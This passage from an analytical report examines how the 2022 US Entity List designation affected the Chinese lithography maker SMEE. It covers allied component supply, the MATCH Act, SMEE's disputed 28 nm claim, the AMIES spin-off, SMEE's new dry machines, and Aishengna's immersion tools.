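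Filings by SMEE's optics suppliers are more useful, though they mostly show changes that came before the listing. Newport had dropped out of UP Optotech's top five suppliers by 2020, two years before the listing. The China Project suggested that UP Optotech may have been trying to reduce its reliance on American supply chains. In its 2022 annual report, UP Optotech wrote that replacing imports was key to escaping foreign "chokeholds". The share of its purchases that came from iC-Haus fell that year, but iC-Haus is German, and the listing was in force for only the last two weeks of 2022.

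Even with good sales data, it would be hard to separate the listing's effect from that of the October 2022 rule, which came ten weeks earlier and covered many of the same parts. If an American company stopped selling to SMEE that winter, either one could have been the reason, or the company might have decided that selling to a Chinese toolmaker was no longer worth the legal risk.

There is better evidence that the restrictions left a large gap. SemiAnalysis pointed out in early 2023 that an agreement between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to restrict lithography exports did not cover the component supply chain. It noted that ASML suppliers, such as the German lens maker Zeiss, were expanding in China through joint ventures, and argued that their technology could easily reach SMEE. SemiAnalysis did not document a case of this happening.

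McGuire made a similar argument nearly three years later. He had worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. He told the subcommittee that the United States had blocked component sales to most of China's major toolmakers, but its allies had not, and that the toolmakers kept buying from allied companies, which "significantly" weakened the US controls. Japan and the United States are the two largest suppliers of these subsystems, and manufacturers often design tools to accept versions from several vendors. A toolmaker that loses its American supplier can therefore often turn to a Japanese one.

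McGuire was arguing for tighter controls, and he gave no figures for SMEE. His point about interchangeable parts may apply less to lithography than to other tools, since a projection lens is harder to replace than a vacuum pump. But his description of the law matches the example above, in which the Japanese glass needs no US license. He also recommended applying footnote 5's foreign direct product rule to all Chinese toolmakers, which would close much of this gap for SMEE.

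Congress has also looked at components, although its most detailed figures cover finished machines. The House Select Committee on the CCP's October 2025 investigation, *Selling the Forges of the Future*, found that China spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from the five leading toolmakers, 66 percent more than in 2022. Those sales went largely to chipmakers, so they are little guide to what SMEE could buy. The investigation's recommendations included restricting exports of components important for making chipmaking equipment, according to the committee's Democrats. In February 2026, senior lawmakers from both parties asked the administration to press allies for countrywide controls on equipment and subcomponents "that China cannot produce indigenously", India Weekly reported. Their request suggests that allied supply had not stopped.

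The main proposal before Congress is the MATCH Act. It would give the US government 150 days to assess whether allies had adopted comparable restrictions on chipmaking equipment and its servicing. If they had not, the Commerce Department would have to extend US controls to equipment from those countries. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that in late November 2026, supporters were trying to pass the act as part of the annual defense bill, while the Dutch government was lobbying to have it removed from that bill. If the act becomes law, its effect on SMEE will depend on whether the controls cover components sold to Chinese toolmakers as well as finished machines sold to chipmakers.

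## SMEE's response and its machines since the listing

SMEE and its shareholders have made no known public statements about the listing. *US blacklists more Chinese tech firms* (Alper, 2022) reports that the company did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment in December 2022. There is also no known petition for removal, though a company can petition BIS without announcing it.

Within a day, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson said Washington had stretched the concept of national security too far and abused its export controls, according to Xinhua's *China opposes US placing 36 Chinese entities on export controls 'entity list'* (2022). The ministry promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies but did not specify them. It also welcomed the removal of 25 Chinese organizations from the Unverified List as a sign that the two sides could settle specific concerns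 by talking.

China's embassy in Washington accused the United States of "blatant economic coercion and bullying", Alper reported. Both statements were about the whole batch of listings, and neither addressed the allegation that SMEE had bought American goods to support the military.

### The 28 nm claim of December 2023

When BIS listed SMEE, the company's immersion machine for the 28 nm node was already a year late. In August 2023, the state-controlled *Global Times* reported that SMEE was on track to present it by the end of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Firm's 'Breakthrough' 28nm Chipmaking Tool to Debut Soon*. SMEE was expected to build the machine, called the SSA800-10W, from Chinese components.

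On December 19, Zhangjiang Group, one of SMEE's state-owned backers, wrote on WeChat that SMEE had "successfully developed a 28nm lithography machine", as translated in TrendForce's *Reports of SMEE Successfully Developing 28nm Lithography Machine* (2023). Shares in Zhangjiang's listed subsidiary, SMEE's fourth-largest shareholder, rose as much as 8 percent, Bloomberg reported. Zhangjiang then removed the 28 nm claim from the post, which still praised SMEE as the only Chinese company to have mastered lithography machines.

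Zhangjiang did not explain the edit. Hutcheson, in *The Chip Insider®*, a newsletter from the research firm TechInsights, noted that WeChat comments about the machine had also disappeared, and suggested that its reported 28 nm capability may have been the reason. On that reading, the claim was true but too sensitive to publish while Washington was looking for new targets. But Zhangjiang would also have had good reason to delete the claim if it had overstated SMEE's progress and moved a share price by doing so. The word "developed" could describe anything from a first prototype to a machine ready for a factory.

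Later events favor the more modest interpretation. No chipmaker is known to have used an SSA800-10W in production. More than two years after the post, TrendForce's *China's Lithography Push* (2026) cited an earlier Chinese report that SMEE was still developing a 28 nm immersion model and that its 90 nm machine was the one in mass production.

SMEE has also worked on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which is used to make chips with the finest features. By 2024 it had applied for a patent on an EUV machine. A patent application doesn't require a working machine, so the filing is evidence of research and little more. According to Kharon, a commercial data firm, Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had a working EUV prototype, assembled partly from second-hand components of older ASML machines. Kharon does not connect that prototype to SMEE.

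### The spin-off of the packaging business

SMEE had been preparing to go public since 2017. TrendForce, citing the Chinese outlet ICRANK, reported that it withdrew the plan in October 2024. Four months later, SMEE spun off its packaging business, the part of the company that had been a commercial success, as AMIES Technology.

AMIES is not on the Entity List. Kharon found that SMEE had transferred full or joint ownership of several thousand patents to AMIES, many of them on wafer alignment, laser heating and lithography. An AMIES employee told a Chinese newspaper that the company's core staff and technical assets came from SMEE. The companies also share two direct minority owners, several state-owned parents higher in the ownership chain, and some board members.

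In August 2025, six months after its founding, AMIES held a ceremony for its 500th stepper, a type of lithography machine that exposes a wafer one patch at a time. The count almost certainly includes machines that SMEE made before the split, since a new company could hardly have built 500 that quickly. The 500th was intended for SJ Semiconductor, a packaging company that has been on the Entity List since 2020. That November, AMIES shipped its first 350 nm stepper, designed for products such as power devices and radio chips.

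From December 2025, SMEE also sold AMIES two wholly owned subsidiaries: Shanghai Weiyao, which processes metal parts, and Shanghai Dongshu, an investment company. Flanders-China's *China's ASML challenger SMEE to focus on tool development* values the Weiyao deal at 228.5 million yuan. TrendForce reports the same figure, but as the capital AMIES has committed to Weiyao, which may differ from the price it paid.

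The affiliates rule briefly extended Entity List restrictions to companies that listed parties own. BIS suspended it a month before the sales began. If the rule comes back into force in January 2027, it would cover any subsidiary SMEE still owns outright. It would cover Weiyao and Dongshu only if listed companies turn out to own at least half of AMIES.

Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at CSET, told Kharon that the spin-off could have legitimate business motives. Whatever the intention, he said, SMEE had created a company that can buy American goods more easily. AMIES still could not buy American parts and pass them to SMEE, but SMEE's Entity List entry does not restrict AMIES's purchases for its own machines.

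The split may not be complete. DIGITIMES described the systems that SMEE showed in November 2026 as covering both front-end production and advanced packaging.

There is little public information on how the listing affected SMEE's finances. The company never held a share sale, which would have required it to publish detailed accounts. Kharon says SMEE's business "appeared to stall" before the spin-off, but neither Kharon nor TrendForce gives revenue or profit figures. In December 2025, SMEE won a government contract to supply one lithography machine for about 110 million yuan ($15.5 million), TMTPost reported. Flanders-China identifies the machine as an SSC800/10.

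### The dry machines of November 2026

SMEE showed that model and a second one, the SSB800, at a trade fair in Shanghai in November 2026. Visitors saw transparent cutaways rather than working machines, but SMEE says both models are on sale.

The names are easy to mix up with the machine in the 2023 announcement:

| Machine | Light source | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB800 | i-line, 365 nm | Dry | On sale, according to SMEE |
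| SSC800 | KrF, 248 nm | Dry | On sale, according to SMEE; one government contract known |
| SSA800-10W | ArF, 193 nm | Immersion | Still in development at last report |

Neither machine on sale is an immersion tool or can replace one. Chipmakers still need many i-line and KrF machines, because many layers of even an advanced chip, and nearly all layers of older types, have coarse patterns. But the November announcement is not evidence either way about whether SMEE can make the 28 nm machine.

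SMEE's claims about the two machines, as 21世纪经济报道 reported them, mostly concern how they compare with foreign machines and how they perform in factories. The company says their imaging matches leading foreign products of the same type. On overlay (how accurately each layer lands on the one below) and the number of wafers processed per hour, it says only that they are closely chasing the international standard, an admission that they are still behind on both.

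SMEE also gave three figures, none of which anyone outside the company is known to have checked.

The first is the share of key components that are domestic, more than 90 percent. Chinese assemblies can contain foreign parts, and SMEE does not say which components count as key or whether the percentage is by number or by value. SMEE says the lenses and illumination optics, the stages, the wafer handling, and the alignment and leveling sensors are under full Chinese control. It does not say the same of the light source or the control electronics, though they may also be Chinese. The figure covers only the dry machines, not immersion machines, whose lenses and stages are much harder to make.

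SMEE also says that its machines have supported the processing of more than ten million wafers at leading Chinese makers of logic and memory chips. A small fleet could reach that total. If the figure counts each pass of a wafer through a machine, a machine that handles 150 wafers an hour and runs 92 percent of the time would complete about 1.2 million passes a year, and eight such machines could reach ten million in a little over a year. SMEE might instead be counting every wafer that a production line finished with the help of one of its machines, even if that machine exposed only one of several dozen layers. It is also unclear whether the total includes older models.

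The third figure is an effective running rate of over 92 percent. If this is the share of time the machines were available for work, they appear fairly dependable. The rate does not measure how many good chips they produced.

Even allowing for considerable exaggeration, this would be progress. SMEE had dropped its earlier KrF machine for lack of interest, but it now has one with at least one buyer. If its account is right, the new machine is also in regular use in volume production. The known buyer is a public body, though, and may care more about supporting a Chinese supplier than a commercial chipmaker would.

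### The immersion machines and who makes them

China now has domestic immersion machines, but the reports about them do not name SMEE as the maker. In late July 2026, Reuters reported that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, had begun producing them. The report, carried in The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), relied on one unnamed person for the link to Aishengna. Two days earlier, the technology outlet The Information had reported that an unidentified company in Shanghai planned to make about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. The outlet named SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory chipmaker CXMT among the expected customers.

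Reuters called this mass production, a strong term for five machines, while *China's DUV shock* (Li, 2026) described it as limited production. By July 30, Aishengna had delivered its first five machines and they had entered validation, according to *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026). During validation, a chipmaker tests a new machine in its own factory to see whether it is good enough for regular use.

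Aishengna has no website and has published nothing about its work. According to corporate records, it was founded in August 2023 and has a registered capital of 7 billion yuan, about $1 billion. Its two shareholders are both state-owned, and one of them, Shanghai Electric Holding, is from the same industrial group that founded SMEE in 2002.

The more direct tie to SMEE is through staff. Reuters' source said that Aishengna had taken in teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, the Huawei-linked lithography company whose immersion machine SMIC was testing in 2025. Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address in Shanghai, which supports the claim about Yuliangsheng. The claim about SMEE rests on the source alone, and SMEE did not respond to Reuters.

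ICRANK reported that SMEE had transferred its front-end lithography operations to Yuliangsheng and kept next-generation research. Yet SMEE was selling front-end machines under its own name ten months later. One possible explanation is that SMEE transferred its immersion work but kept its dry machines. This is an inference, and neither company has confirmed it.

If the Aishengna machine is based on Yuliangsheng's, its design is probably not new. In an article cited by TrendForce, *Tom's Hardware* noted that Yuliangsheng's machine looked strikingly like one that ASML introduced in 2008 for 32 nm chips. A machine with that design might still make 7 nm chips with multipatterning, which would protect Chinese factories if the Netherlands stopped the sale or servicing of ASML's machines.

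That depends on performance nobody has yet demonstrated in public. Reuters' source expected the machine to need more testing and put it far behind ASML's. After ASML's shares fell 8 percent on the news, analysts at JP Morgan likewise told investors that making a handful of immersion tools is different from making tools that run accurately, quickly and reliably over thousands of wafers.

### Whether the listing slowed SMEE or spurred it

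In December 2022, Song Guoyou, a scholar of international political economy at Fudan University, told the state-run news site Huanqiu that US controls would hold back Chinese companies' research in the short term but speed up China's move to technological self-reliance in the long term.

Some evidence supports the first half of that prediction. SMEE missed the end-of-2023 date for its immersion machine, gave up its share sale, and seems to have lost part of its front-end staff to other companies. The missed date is weak evidence, because SMEE had missed dates before and the factory for the machine's lenses was not due to be finished until September 2023. Better evidence that the listing caused the delay would be a part that SMEE needed and could no longer get, but nobody has publicly identified one.

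The AMIES spin-off is better evidence of the listing's own effect. Moving a business into a new company avoids the listing, which names SMEE, but not the October 2022 rule, which depends on what a part is for. So if access to American goods was one reason for the spin-off, the listing itself must have been hurting SMEE. But TrendForce's account suggests that AMIES could be heading for its own share sale, which would be reason enough to separate a profitable business from an expensive research program. SMEE also waited more than two years after the listing to spin off AMIES.

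Three developments since December 2022 may be evidence that the listing spurred SMEE: the 90 percent figure for domestic parts, a KrF machine that chipmakers now apparently want, and a billion-dollar immersion company that the state set up eight months after the listing. But SMEE published no comparable figure for domestic parts before the listing, so it is unclear how much the share has risen.

The listing also does not readily explain the demand for Chinese lithography machines. It restricts what SMEE can buy, while the demand comes from chipmakers worried about what they can buy themselves. They are worried because of the October 2022 controls and the Dutch restrictions on some of ASML's immersion machines. Both would have sent customers toward SMEE, and public money toward Aishengna, even if BIS had never listed SMEE.

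The listing may have mattered little, because SMEE's move from American to domestic parts was already well under way. The state had been paying Chinese firms to develop lithography components since 2002. By late 2020, press accounts described the planned 28 nm machine as free of American technology, and the American company Newport had dropped out of one optics supplier's top five.

This account is the most persuasive of the three for the immersion program, where SMEE's plans, suppliers and delays all predate the listing, but it probably goes too far if applied to the whole company. BIS said it listed SMEE for acquiring American goods. If that is right, SMEE still had a use for them in 2022. The packaging business in particular sold machines around the world and had no obvious reason to avoid American parts before the listing.

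State funding makes any cost of the listing hard to see. If a ministry or a state-owned shareholder paid to replace an American component, the machine might have arrived on schedule, and the listing would appear to have had no effect. The expense would be in a public budget, mixed with money that China had meant to spend on lithography anyway.
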